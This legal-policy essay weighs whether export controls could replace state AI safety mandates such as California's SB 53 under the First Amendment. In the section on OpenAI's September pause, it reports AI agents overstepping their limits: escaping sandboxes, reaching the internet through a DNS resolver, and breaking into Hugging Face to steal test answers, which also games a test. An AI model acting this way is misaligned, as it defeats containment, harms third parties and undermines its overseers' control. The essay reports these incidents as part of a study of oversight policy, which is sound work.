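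Wide discretion also makes abuse easier. EFF objected that the June order applied only to Anthropic's models, while developers of other models with similar hacking abilities faced only a voluntary testing process. EFF has taken Anthropic's side in related litigation, but the objection does not depend on proving a bad motive. If officials can single out one company by letter, other companies have a reason to avoid annoying them, which is the danger the Supreme Court saw in Minnesota's tax.

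Even a licence with all the *Freedman* safeguards would let officials decide in advance who may receive the weights. A court would have to compare that with a law that lets developers release weights without prior approval but requires them to file a report.

### Duties to publish

A law that compels disclosure can face strict scrutiny even if it prohibits no speech. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The lenient *Zauderer* test did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is controversial. The Court added that California could have run its own advertising campaign. That argument would not help an AI developer much in challenging a disclosure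 duty, because a state cannot advertise test results that only the developer has.

The Ninth Circuit extended this approach to technology companies in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court thought this requirement made companies take positions on controversial subjects and would probably fail strict scrutiny. A less restrictive law could have required companies to disclose whether they moderated each category without having to define it.

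The most important recent ruling is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, on two California climate disclosure laws. In 2023 California became the first state to require large companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions and climate-related financial risks (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). Businesses challenged both laws, and on November 9, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel allowed California to require reports on a company's own emissions and on those from the energy it buys. The panel ruled against requiring reports on emissions from suppliers and customers, and against all of SB 261, the law on financial risk.

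According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the Ninth Circuit treated a company's own emissions data as commercial speech because it is factual information about the company's operations that matters to investors. The court therefore applied only intermediate scrutiny to the requirement to report that data. It relied on studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent under mandatory reporting. It did not decide whether *Zauderer*'s more lenient test applied.

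SB 261 faced strict scrutiny because it made companies predict future legislation, litigation and harm to their reputations, and say how climate change should affect their business strategies. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the challenged requirements failed partly because California had less restrictive alternatives, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly.

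The businesses suggested that the state could estimate emissions itself, and the court's response depended on the level of scrutiny. It rejected this alternative for a company's own emissions, where it applied intermediate scrutiny, but accepted it as less burdensome than requiring reports on suppliers and customers, where it applied strict scrutiny.

SB 53 contains duties of both kinds. A report of stolen model weights states a fact about the developer's own operations, and the developer sends it to the state in confidence. A published framework mostly describes the company's own practices. Both should have a good chance of receiving intermediate scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit. The summary of catastrophic-risk assessments is the part of SB 53 most open to challenge, because the developer has to predict what its model might do and the panel disliked compelled predictions. The state could reasonably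 answer that the prediction concerns the developer's own product, like a drug company's warning about side effects, and that whether a model can help build a nerve agent is a scientific question, however uncertain.

The panel's remark about direct regulation of emissions suggests that a rule about physical conduct can be a less restrictive alternative to compelled speech. This helps a developer, because a chip control is a rule about physical conduct. But the closest AI equivalent to direct emissions regulation would be a domestic law that requires developers to secure their weights or contain dangerous models. If a developer wins on this ground, California might replace a reporting duty with a costlier rule about how the developer runs its data centres.

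The ruling is preliminary, and any petition for rehearing by a larger panel was due around November 23. The Ninth Circuit must also decide xAI's appeal over AB 2013, the law on training data. Judge Bernal found no plan to censor models and thought customers were entitled to consider the training data when choosing one, according to the part of his order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. He therefore used the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech, a form of intermediate scrutiny. He also criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A developer challenging SB 53 would need evidence of how the duty burdens its speech.

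xAI also claims that AB 2013 forces it to reveal trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains. SB 53 is less exposed to that complaint because developers can redact trade secrets. In a brief supporting California, Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, lawyers who usually defend free speech argue that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. Their position is a reminder that disclosure adds to what the public can read, which no export control does.

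### Approval before release

A law that required government approval before release would burden speech much more than SB 53 does. Mark and Scher distinguish a classic prior restraint, which forbids publication outright, from an administrative one, which makes people apply for permission. They class approval laws as administrative and think courts would accept them if the laws set clear standards, required quick decisions, allowed court review and made the government justify each refusal.

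It is less clear that a court would consider such a law content-neutral. Mark and Scher say that stopping a model from giving bioweapon instructions is like banning conduct, but they accept that the instructions would be speech. If strict scrutiny applied, they think the government could rely on *Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court did not require proof of an imminent attack.

The government has rarely met the more demanding standard for a classic restraint. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. A newspaper then published a letter with the key information, and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the order. An approval requirement for open weights has the same weakness if another developer can release a similar model first.

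Most export controls seem to burden less speech than an approval law. An approval law keeps a new model from everyone, including Americans, until an agency agrees, while chip controls don't take a model away from anyone who already has it. The June order is the exception because it also cut off Americans and came with less procedure than Mark and Scher would require of an approval system.

### Speech to people abroad

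A developer might argue that export controls burden less speech because they mainly affect foreigners, who have weaker rights under the US Constitution. The Supreme Court's clearest support for this is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020). Congress had required groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution if they received money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad. In 2013 the Court held that the requirement violated the rights of American groups. In 2020 it ruled 5–3 that their foreign affiliates had no such rights, because they were separate foreign organisations operating abroad.

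Under that decision, a programmer in Toronto probably cannot bring a First Amendment claim over losing access to Fable 5. The decision does not settle whether Anthropic has a right to answer him. A foreigner living in the United States is in a stronger position, since the Supreme Court recognised in *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945) that freedom of speech extends to resident foreigners. The deemed-export rule therefore restricts some people who have First Amendment rights of their own.

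*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) protects communication that Americans receive from abroad. Federal law required the Post Office to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee sent in a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it burdened Americans who wanted to read the material. Blackman (2020), in *The Right to Code and Share Arms*, lists *Lamont* among the cases that establish a right to receive information as well as to express it. But Blackman, a law professor who represented Defense Distributed, was defending a right to publish to Americans, and *Lamont* barely addresses speech that an American sends abroad.

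In *Bullfrog Films v. Wick* (1988), the Ninth Circuit rejected the government's argument that the First Amendment offers less protection to speech aimed abroad. The US Information Agency issued certificates that helped educational films avoid import duties in other countries. Its rules excluded films that tried to influence opinion, so it refused certificates to several American documentaries, on subjects such as uranium mining and Nicaragua. The court held the rules unconstitutional. *Bullfrog* is still binding in California, so it helps a speaker there more than *Bernstein* can.

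The Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether the First Amendment reaches beyond the country's borders. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), it assumed so without deciding, and upheld the government's revocation of the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad. In *The Cosmopolitan First Amendment* (2013), the law professor Timothy Zick criticises the tendency to treat free speech as a domestic matter and argues for stronger protection of communication across borders.

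National security can still outweigh a right to speak to foreigners, as it did in *Humanitarian Law Project*, where the speakers planned to work directly with terrorist groups. But the Court said it was not approving limits on independent speech, even speech that helped such groups. By analogy, a developer would have a weak claim if it trained a Chinese military institute to use its model, but a much stronger one if it posted research for anyone to read, even if the same institute downloaded it.

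An American's speech to foreigners does not clearly receive less protection than speech to other Americans. The better argument for export controls is that the government often has a stronger reason to restrict speech to foreign audiences.

### When both audiences use the same website

An export control could still avoid restricting Americans if exporters could separate American users from foreign ones. That is easy with chips, because a shipment has a destination, but difficult with hosted models and close to impossible with publicly downloadable weights.

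The judges in *Defense Distributed* disagreed about what follows from this. Judge Davis wrote that posting the gun files would undoubtedly be legal if only American citizens could download them, but that the case concerned unrestricted worldwide downloads. On this view, the company's domestic speech remained free because it could still share the files within the United States by other means.

Jones thought the government was censoring domestic speech because a foreigner might see it. The State Department had suggested that the company could verify the citizenship of people who wanted the files, which she called "ludicrous" because people can easily lie online. She also saw an inconsistency in the government's position that Americans could circulate the same data in libraries and at conferences, since foreigners can enter both.

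In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Justice Department lawyers repeatedly advised that prepublication review of unclassified technical data would probably be unconstitutional when the author did not mean to deliver it to particular foreigners. Blackman similarly argues that Americans have a right to share information with one another in public even if foreigners incidentally see it.

Jones has the better argument about the size of the burden, because a control on public posting also stops Americans from publishing to one another. Davis's concern about files that stay online forever may justify that burden, but it does not reduce it.

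### How the tools compare

The following table shows how each type of law would affect four acts, assuming that each law stands alone.

| Act | Chip export control | Export licence for weights | Export licence for access | Domestic duty to publish | Domestic approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a chip to a foreign buyer | May need a licence, but the sale is not speech | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
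| Posting weights for anyone to download | No effect | Free under the 2025 exemption; otherwise needs permission | No effect | Allowed if the developer also publishes a report | Forbidden until the agency approves |
| Serving a foreign user | No effect | No effect while the weights stay in the United States | Needs permission, and Americans may lose access too | Allowed if the developer also publishes a report | Forbidden until the agency approves |
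| Publishing a safety report | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory | The agency needs evidence, but the developer may not have to publish it |

Chip controls burden less speech than almost any domestic mandate. The only likely exceptions are duties that do not burden speech at all, such as a requirement to lock the server room. The developer's argument against those duties fails anyway, because it assumes that the duty burdens speech.

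Licences for weights are harder to compare with domestic duties because the result depends on whether weights are speech. If they are not, reviving BIS's 2025 rule, with its exemption for published weights, would burden almost no speech, and SB 53's duty to publish a risk summary would be the heavier burden. If they are, the rule would require permission to share unpublished weights with a colleague in a country such as Brazil, while SB 53 requires no such permission. A court that followed *Zauderer* would probably consider the publication duty lighter, but one that followed *Riley* might hesitate to do so.

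If weights count as speech, requiring a licence to export them, without the exemption, would burden more speech than SB 53 does, because it would stop developers from publishing weights to Americans as well as foreigners. Requiring a licence for access to a hosted model would usually burden more speech too, because users read most of the model's answers and the developer may be unable to tell which users are foreign.

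## Whether export controls address the same catastrophic risks

Chip controls burden little or no speech, but a court would accept them as an alternative to a safety mandate only if they served the same purpose. Whether they do depends on how a catastrophe would happen. A foreign state could build a dangerous model, or a thief could steal an American model's weights. Someone in the United States could misuse a hosted model, and anyone could misuse an open-weight model. A developer could also lose control of a model inside its own company.

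The table shows what each kind of law could do about these dangers. The last column covers any duty a legislature might impose, including duties much stricter than those in SB 53.

| Danger | Chip export controls | Export licence for weights | Export licence for access | Domestic duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state builds a dangerous model | Slow its training | Stop legal sales of American weights to it | Make distillation harder | Almost no effect |
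| A thief steals an American developer's weights | Limit how many copies a foreign thief can run | Little effect, since thieves do not apply for licences | No effect | Could require better security |
| An American misuses a hosted model | No effect | No effect | No effect | Could require safeguards |
| Someone misuses an open-weight model | May delay foreign models | No effect if published weights are exempt | No effect | Could require a report or approval before an American release |
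| A developer loses control of its own model | No effect | Almost no effect | No effect | Could require containment, monitoring and incident reports |

### Foreign models and stolen weights

Chip controls are most useful against a foreign state that trains its own model. They have helped limit China's computing power, even though Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Domestic duties do very little against such a state. SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a large enough model, with no exception for foreigners, but California has almost no way to make a Chinese military laboratory publish a safety framework.

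Chip controls are much less useful once a thief has the weights, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model with 1 trillion weights takes up about 2,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 could hold it. Compressing each weight from two bytes to half a byte usually makes the model's output somewhat worse, but it would shrink the model to 500 gigabytes, which fits on seven chips. Running the model would take some extra memory, but still far fewer chips than the 20,000 a developer might use for two months to train one. A chip shortage could therefore stop a foreign state from running a stolen model on a huge scale, but it would not stop a small group from asking the model how to make a nerve agent.

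Export controls on weights mainly restrain companies that obey the law. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also covered foreign-made weights that someone had fine-tuned or compressed. This might have helped prosecutors pursue companies that traded in altered copies of a stolen model, but it would not have stopped someone from stealing the model from a data centre in California. A domestic duty to secure the weights would address theft more directly.

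SB 53 only partly addresses model theft, since it leaves the methods to developers and requires them to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that developers should have to report model theft even before it harms anyone. That seems right, since a report is most useful while officials can still respond.

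### Misuse at home

None of the export controls would stop an American citizen in Ohio from using an American company's hosted model to plan a chemical attack. The developer has its chips legally, the weights stay on its servers, and the user is not a foreign person. The June 2026 order could have stopped this user from using Fable 5, but only as a side effect of Anthropic switching the model off for everyone.

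SB 53 would require a large developer to describe its precautions against such an attack and follow them. A stricter law could require the developer to block requests for help with chemical weapons. Access controls would be more useful against an attacker abroad, although he could still borrow an American's account.

For open-weight models, the effect of each policy largely depends on where the developer is based. An American developer that posts weights needs no export licence, but SB 53 requires a transparency report. If a Chinese developer posts them, American export controls do not restrict people in the United States from downloading them, because that is an import. Chip controls might have delayed the model, but a state law would probably have had little influence on its developer. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, acknowledged part of this problem when he told the San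 Francisco news site Mission Local that many of the open models now freely available come from overseas.

### OpenAI's September pause

Export controls are most clearly mismatched to the risk that a developer loses control of its own model. On September 20, 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on an information-search task in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have had no internet access. But the model could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use, and it sent queries through the resolver to a public chatbot, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

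The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

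Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes stronger controls. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

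OpenAI was testing its own model on its own systems. It was not exporting chips or weights or serving a foreign customer, so no export control would have applied.

The September incident was minor, but OpenAI's agents had done much worse in July. During a test of their hacking abilities, with some safeguards switched off, they used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. The broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

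An escaped model can also cause harm abroad without an export. TechSpot reported that in June an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on a website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent reached a foreign computer, but doing so does not send the model there. If a model copied its own weights to a foreign server, a weights control might make the developer liable for an unlicensed export, but only after the developer had lost control of the model.

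### What SB 53 did about these incidents

The OpenAI incidents show that export controls miss an important danger, but are weaker evidence that SB 53 addresses it. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services said at an August 10 hearing that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local.

According to Arnold and Llerena, California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories of critical safety incident. Three of the categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the behaviour shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just used every available means to complete the task. It is harder still to show that an attack with no injuries and little financial loss materially increased the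 risk of mass death. The September incident, in which the model reached only a chatbot, was probably even further from the threshold.

SB 53 also requires confidential summaries of risks from internal use. These might mention weaknesses in a sandbox, but the statute does not guarantee that officials will learn about a particular escape.

A developer could therefore argue that export controls and SB 53's reporting duties were equally useless on September 20. The state would reply that the duties may help before something goes wrong, by giving a company a reason to examine its containment. This is plausible, but the incidents do not show it.

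A duty to keep sandboxes closed and shutdown systems working would fit the September incident much better. But that duty mainly regulates conduct, so the developer would have trouble showing that it burdens speech. The duties most open to a First Amendment challenge affect containment indirectly, so the OpenAI example is less damaging to the developer's argument than it first appears.

OpenAI supports more domestic regulation. It asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI called on governments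 to require developers to secure the systems they control. A state could cite these statements as evidence that a leading developer thinks domestic duties are necessary, though other developers could still disagree.

### How a court might describe the government's interest

Two judges who agree on all these facts could still disagree about whether export controls are an adequate alternative, because they might describe the mandate's purpose differently.

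Export controls are the obvious tool for keeping dangerous AI from adversaries. They make it harder for a hostile state to train a model, buy American weights or learn from an American model's answers. A public report on a model in California would contribute much less to that goal. But export controls are less suited to preventing catastrophes caused by models developed in the United States, because they do not address misuse by Americans or most cases in which a developer loses control of its model.

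SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk supports the second description because it covers models that escape their developer's control. On its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, Cal OES explains how developers can submit confidential reports and emphasises that collective safety depends partly on developers taking care in proportion to foreseeable risks.

A developer could answer that the state's real concern is preventing deaths, and that a foreign terrorist with an American model could kill as many people as an American could. This is a fair point, and it makes controls on weights and access relevant to part of the state's purpose, but those controls don't address the risk of a model escaping its sandbox.

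California might also claim an interest in obtaining information. Arnold and Llerena think mandatory reporting can narrow the gap between what AI companies and governments know about the technology. Chip controls would be a very poor substitute for such reporting, because records of where processors were shipped don't include how a model behaved during a test.

A court may not accept providing information as a sufficient purpose in itself. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), the Second Circuit ruled against a Vermont law that required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. It held that consumer curiosity alone was not a strong enough interest. New York, which is in the same circuit, would do better to argue that information about frontier models helps officials prevent deaths.

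If Congress passed its own mandate, it could justify the law as protection against foreign adversaries, which might persuade judges to defer to it. But that justification would also make export controls look like a closer substitute. Judges might defer less to a law justified by the risk of accidents at American developers, though such a law would be much harder to replace with export controls.

### The objection that a mandate ignores foreign developers

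A developer could also argue that the mandate is underinclusive, meaning that it leaves out much of the problem it is supposed to address. If California is worried about mass death, the developer would say, it makes little sense to regulate a few American companies while anyone in the state can download a powerful Chinese model.

The Supreme Court took this kind of objection seriously in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale or rental of violent video games to children but did not restrict other violent entertainment, such as cartoons. This made the Court doubt that the state was really pursuing the interest it claimed. A law with large gaps may be a way of punishing a disfavoured speaker, or it may achieve too little to justify any burden on speech.

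The state would rely on *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015). Florida barred judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money, although their campaign committees could ask and the candidates could write thank-you notes. The Supreme Court upheld the rule, reasoning that a state need not address every part of a problem at once and may focus on what it considers most pressing. Only four of the five justices in the majority applied strict scrutiny, which probably explains why the Court did not count the case in *Paxton*. In *TikTok*, the Court repeated the reasoning when the company objected that other apps could collect just as much data about Americans.

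California has the stronger argument here. It has a legitimate reason to focus on developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because they have some of the most capable models and its courts can easily reach them. SB 53 does not exempt foreign developers, so the gap in covering them is mostly a problem of enforcement. The $500 million revenue threshold leaves a more deliberate gap, since a smaller company could also train a dangerous model, but the state can argue that larger companies can better bear the costs.

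Foreign open-weight models limit what the mandate can achieve, since careful handling of an American model may only delay the danger. But chip controls have the same weakness, so the developer cannot use foreign models to show that the controls work better than the mandate.

The underinclusiveness objection is also in tension with the proposal to rely on export controls. If a developer objects that California has left foreign developers alone, the state could reply that federal export controls already deal with them and that California is handling the part of the problem those controls leave out.

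### Predictions about disasters that have not happened

Under strict scrutiny, the state has to prove that export controls would be less effective than its law. For loss of control, it can easily show, without a statistical study, that a licence requirement does not apply if there is no export. The state also has to prove that its own disclosure duty makes a loss-of-control accident less likely, which is harder.

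*Brown* shows how demanding strict scrutiny can be. California relied on psychological studies to argue that violent video games harm children, but the studies mostly found correlations and did not prove causation. The state asked the Supreme Court to defer to its prediction of harm. The Court refused and held that ambiguous evidence was not enough, because the government bears the risk of uncertainty.

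Under intermediate scrutiny, the government can rely much more on prediction. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1997), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to uphold a law that required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations. Congress had predicted that without the law, many stations would lose viewers and advertising, and some would fail. The Court asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, and said Congress did not have to wait for the whole harm to occur.

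An AI safety law would benefit greatly from this approach, because nobody can run an experiment to count the catastrophes it prevents. The July attack on Hugging Face and later disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about agents that broke into other organisations' systems give a legislature reasonable grounds to expect more serious accidents. A state legislature may get less deference than Congress did, but it can cite these incidents as evidence.

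In *Sanchez*, California could cite studies that linked mandatory reporting to lower emissions. It is much harder to find evidence that disclosure duties have reduced AI risks, and SB 53 has no comparable record. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill did not set standards for the disclosures. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, Mission Local reported. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed. If the definition of an incident remains this narrow, the report may contain very little.

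Some voluntary disclosures show how information can reduce harm. During its September pause, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers released updated versions after OpenAI disclosed the flaw, Reuters reported. By contrast, Australian authorities did not learn about the June Medicare incident until September. A duty to report promptly could have given them more time to respond, if it covered incidents without injuries.

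A developer would answer that companies already disclose such things without a mandate, but a company that discloses voluntarily can limit what outsiders learn. OpenAI disclosed six incidents on September 16 and began a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). However, it restricted the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how effective the related safeguards were, Mission Local reported.

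California could strengthen its case by requiring reports of serious escapes before anyone dies. Arnold and Llerena favour broader reporting that makes limited demands and protects confidential information. Their approach would make the duty more useful while keeping the burden on speech modest. A duty to publish every detail might inform the public better, but it would be easier to challenge.

### The strongest case for relying on chips

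The best argument for export controls as a substitute for domestic mandates relies on the scarcity of computing power. Suppose only frontier models can cause a catastrophe, and training one takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. Then only a few organisations can create the danger, and the government can reduce their number by controlling who gets the chips. It can do this before a model exists and without requiring anyone to publish predictions about mass casualties.

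On this view, the remaining American developers already have strong reasons to be careful, because an accident could expose them to lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September without a court order. A hostile government might be less cautious, so keeping chips away from it could prevent more harm than collecting reports from companies in California. If a court accepted that estimate, the fourth premise would look quite strong.

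Export controls leave the largest supply of chips with American developers, the same developers whose agents escaped this year. The controls can reduce the number of dangerous models built abroad, but they do nothing about the dangers of building them in the United States. The second pause, weeks after OpenAI had announced improved security, suggests that a developer's own incentives are not always enough to prevent these dangers.

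The developer could also propose that the government license large chip purchases within the United States. That would cover American developers and might burden little speech, but it would be a domestic safety mandate, not an export control.

### Why the two kinds of law can depend on each other

Export controls and domestic duties make more sense as complements, because they cover different dangers and each can make the other work better. Restricting chips to slow a foreign rival achieves much less if the rival can steal finished weights from a poorly guarded American data centre, so a domestic security duty would protect the advantage that the chip controls are meant to preserve.

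Chip controls can give American developers time to test their models before foreign competitors catch up. BIS hoped for the same benefit from its 2025 control on weights. But extra time makes models safer only if developers use it to test and fix them, and developers under commercial pressure might use it to train the next model instead.

The government also needs information to decide which models to control. Regular reports on model abilities and safeguards could have given officials better evidence before the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, especially if an independent evaluator had checked them. If a court strikes down a requirement for such reports because export controls are available, the government could be less able to use those controls well.

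## Whether a state can be told to rely on a federal tool

California could not replace SB 53 with export controls, even if they prevented catastrophes equally well, because licensing exports is a federal responsibility. Since the leading mandates are state laws, a court could reject the developer's argument for failing the requirement that an alternative be available, before comparing burdens or effectiveness.

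### Why California cannot run its own export controls

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations and makes federal law override any state law that conflicts with it, a rule called preemption. Courts also infer from the foreign commerce power that states may not obstruct trade with other countries, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject.

The closest precedent is *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), a Supreme Court case about sanctions. In June 1996 Massachusetts barred its agencies from buying from most companies that did business with Burma, then under military rule. Three months later, Congress imposed narrower sanctions of its own and let the President add to them, end them if Burma made progress on democracy and human rights, or waive them for national security.

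The Court ruled unanimously against Massachusetts because a state boycott with no end date left the President with less to offer Burma's rulers in return for reform, and because it penalised business that Congress had chosen to permit. Massachusetts argued that the state and federal laws had the same goal and that some companies could obey both. The Court answered that sanctions exist "not only to bar what they prohibit but to allow what they permit". It made no difference that Massachusetts was only deciding how to spend its own money.

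A Californian chip control would have the same problem. Nvidia has its headquarters in Santa Clara, so California might try to ban it from selling H200s to China. Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to consider those sales case by case. Nvidia could obey both governments by refusing every Chinese order, but California would then have cancelled a concession the President had decided to make. If California copied the federal rules exactly, its rules would differ from the federal ones the next time BIS changed them.

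In *Crosby*, the Court interpreted a statute about one country and did not decide whether the Massachusetts law also violated the foreign commerce power or the federal power over foreign affairs. But the Export Control Reform Act gives the executive similar discretion over which exports to allow, so the Court's reasoning should apply to it too.

Courts can strike down a state law even when no federal law conflicts with it. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), an Oregon resident died without a will, leaving heirs in East Germany. Oregon let foreigners abroad inherit only if, among other conditions, they proved that their government would not confiscate the money. State judges therefore had to assess communist governments and the honesty of their diplomats, and Bulgaria complained to the State Department after one such ruling. The Supreme Court held that Oregon had intruded on foreign affairs,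 although the Justice Department did not claim that the law unduly interfered with American diplomacy. A California export office would have to make similar judgements, for instance about whether a Malaysian data centre was likely to pass chips to the Chinese army.

The third case is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003, reproduced on FindLaw). To help Holocaust survivors and their families claim on unpaid policies, California had ordered insurers in the state to disclose every policy that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. An insurer that refused would lose its state licence. President Clinton, however, had agreed with Germany that a voluntary commission would handle such claims. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against California. Justice David Souter wrote that the state was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves",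 and that the Court's decision did not depend on which method would work better.

*Garamendi* could threaten SB 53, because it also concerned a California disclosure law. A developer could argue that the President has again chosen cooperation over compulsion, since the June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary process for showing new models to the government. The comparison is weak for now. The law in *Garamendi* clashed with agreements between the President and foreign governments, and it singled out decades-old European insurance policies. SB 53 applies to every large developer and concerns present dangers to Californians. The objection would become more serious if the President signed an international agreement that relied on voluntary safety reports.

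### Montana's ban on TikTok

Montana tried to deal with a foreign threat by itself in 2023, when it passed the first statewide ban on TikTok. Its backers presented the ban as a chance to act where the federal government had not, according to ASIL Insights (2024), a publication on international law. Judge Donald Molloy of the federal district court in Montana blocked the law a month before it was due to take effect, finding that the challengers would probably win on free speech and preemption (*Montana TikTok Ban Preliminary Injunction Opinion*, 2023). *TikTok v. Montana*, a journal article about the decision, notes that he also found a violation of the limits on state interference with foreign commerce.

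The free speech part of his opinion bears directly on the export control argument. Molloy applied intermediate scrutiny and held that stopping Chinese espionage was not an important interest for a state, because foreign affairs belong to the federal government. Montana compared its ban to a state law against terrorism. Molloy replied that such a law would protect residents from violence, while Montana had banned TikTok because of its connection to one foreign country.

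Under this reasoning, the developer gains little from the export control argument, however California describes the purpose of SB 53. If the state defended the law as a way to keep AI from foreign adversaries, a court could reject that interest without considering alternatives. If the state says it wants to protect Californians from mass death, as the law's text suggests, the interest is legitimate, but export controls address much less of that danger.

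Molloy's ruling was preliminary and does not bind other judges, but the Ninth Circuit precedent he relied on binds federal trial judges in California. Under that precedent, a state law is preempted if it intrudes on foreign affairs and has "no serious claim to be addressing a traditional state responsibility". A law meant to protect residents from weapons and cyberattacks has such a claim.

Chan (2024) argued that TikTok's victory over Montana's ban was a bad sign for any challenge to a federal one, and the Supreme Court did uphold Congress's law a year later. Both laws let TikTok avoid a ban through a sale, and Montana's required a buyer from outside the countries that the United States designates as adversaries. Much of the difference in outcome therefore came from which government had acted. The evidence probably mattered too, because Montana supported its claims about Chinese control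 mainly with news articles.

### Whether a federal tool can count against a state law

In *McCullen*, the Supreme Court faulted Massachusetts for neglecting "less intrusive tools readily available to it". "To it" means to Massachusetts, and the tools were ones the state could use, such as its own criminal laws and court orders against individuals. The Court mentioned a federal clinic law as a model for the state to copy. "Readily" also suggests that a state should be able to use the tool without waiting for another government.

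On this reading, export controls are not available to California, which can neither issue a federal licence nor create one of its own. Some federal statutes let state attorneys general enforce them, and a court might reasonably treat those as state tools, but the Export Control Reform Act gives states no such role. Still, the question of whether a purely federal tool counts did not arise in *McCullen*, so a developer could fairly object to resting the answer on two words.

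The developer would probably cite *Boos v. Barry* (1988). A law for the District of Columbia banned signs that criticised a foreign government within 500 feet of its embassy. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because a less restrictive law was readily available, namely a federal statute that made it a crime to intimidate, coerce or harass foreign officials.

That statute did not yet protect embassies in the District. Congress had asked the District to reconsider the sign ban, and the District had repealed it on condition that Congress first extend the federal statute there. *Boos* shows that an alternative can count before it applies to the people concerned. It gives much weaker support for telling a state to rely on a federal tool, because Congress had enacted both the sign ban, in 1938, and the federal statute, and could extend the milder law itself.

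The Supreme Court does not seem to have decided whether a state law can fail because of an alternative that only the federal government could adopt. The developer's best argument is that it should not have weaker rights against a state just because the state has fewer powers than the federal government. Publishing a risk summary is the same burden whichever government requires it. If a federal licence already prevents a particular harm, it is hard to see why California needs to burden speech to prevent the same harm.

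This argument is persuasive for federal controls that are already in force. A court can consider them as part of the situation California faces, even though the state doesn't run them. The government would not have run the filters in *Ashcroft* either, since parents would have installed them.

But under this argument, the developer can point only to controls that already exist. As of early December 2026, these cover advanced chips but not, in practice, model weights or access to hosted models. California could ask BIS for a stricter rule, as anyone could. But if a court ruled against the state because BIS might have written such a rule, it would be holding California responsible for a federal decision.

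Another reason to treat states differently is that they cannot enact federal controls. When a court strikes down a law because a less restrictive tool exists, the government that lost can usually adopt that tool. If California lost because of a hypothetical federal control on model weights, its residents might have neither the state law nor the federal control.

### A mandate enacted by Congress

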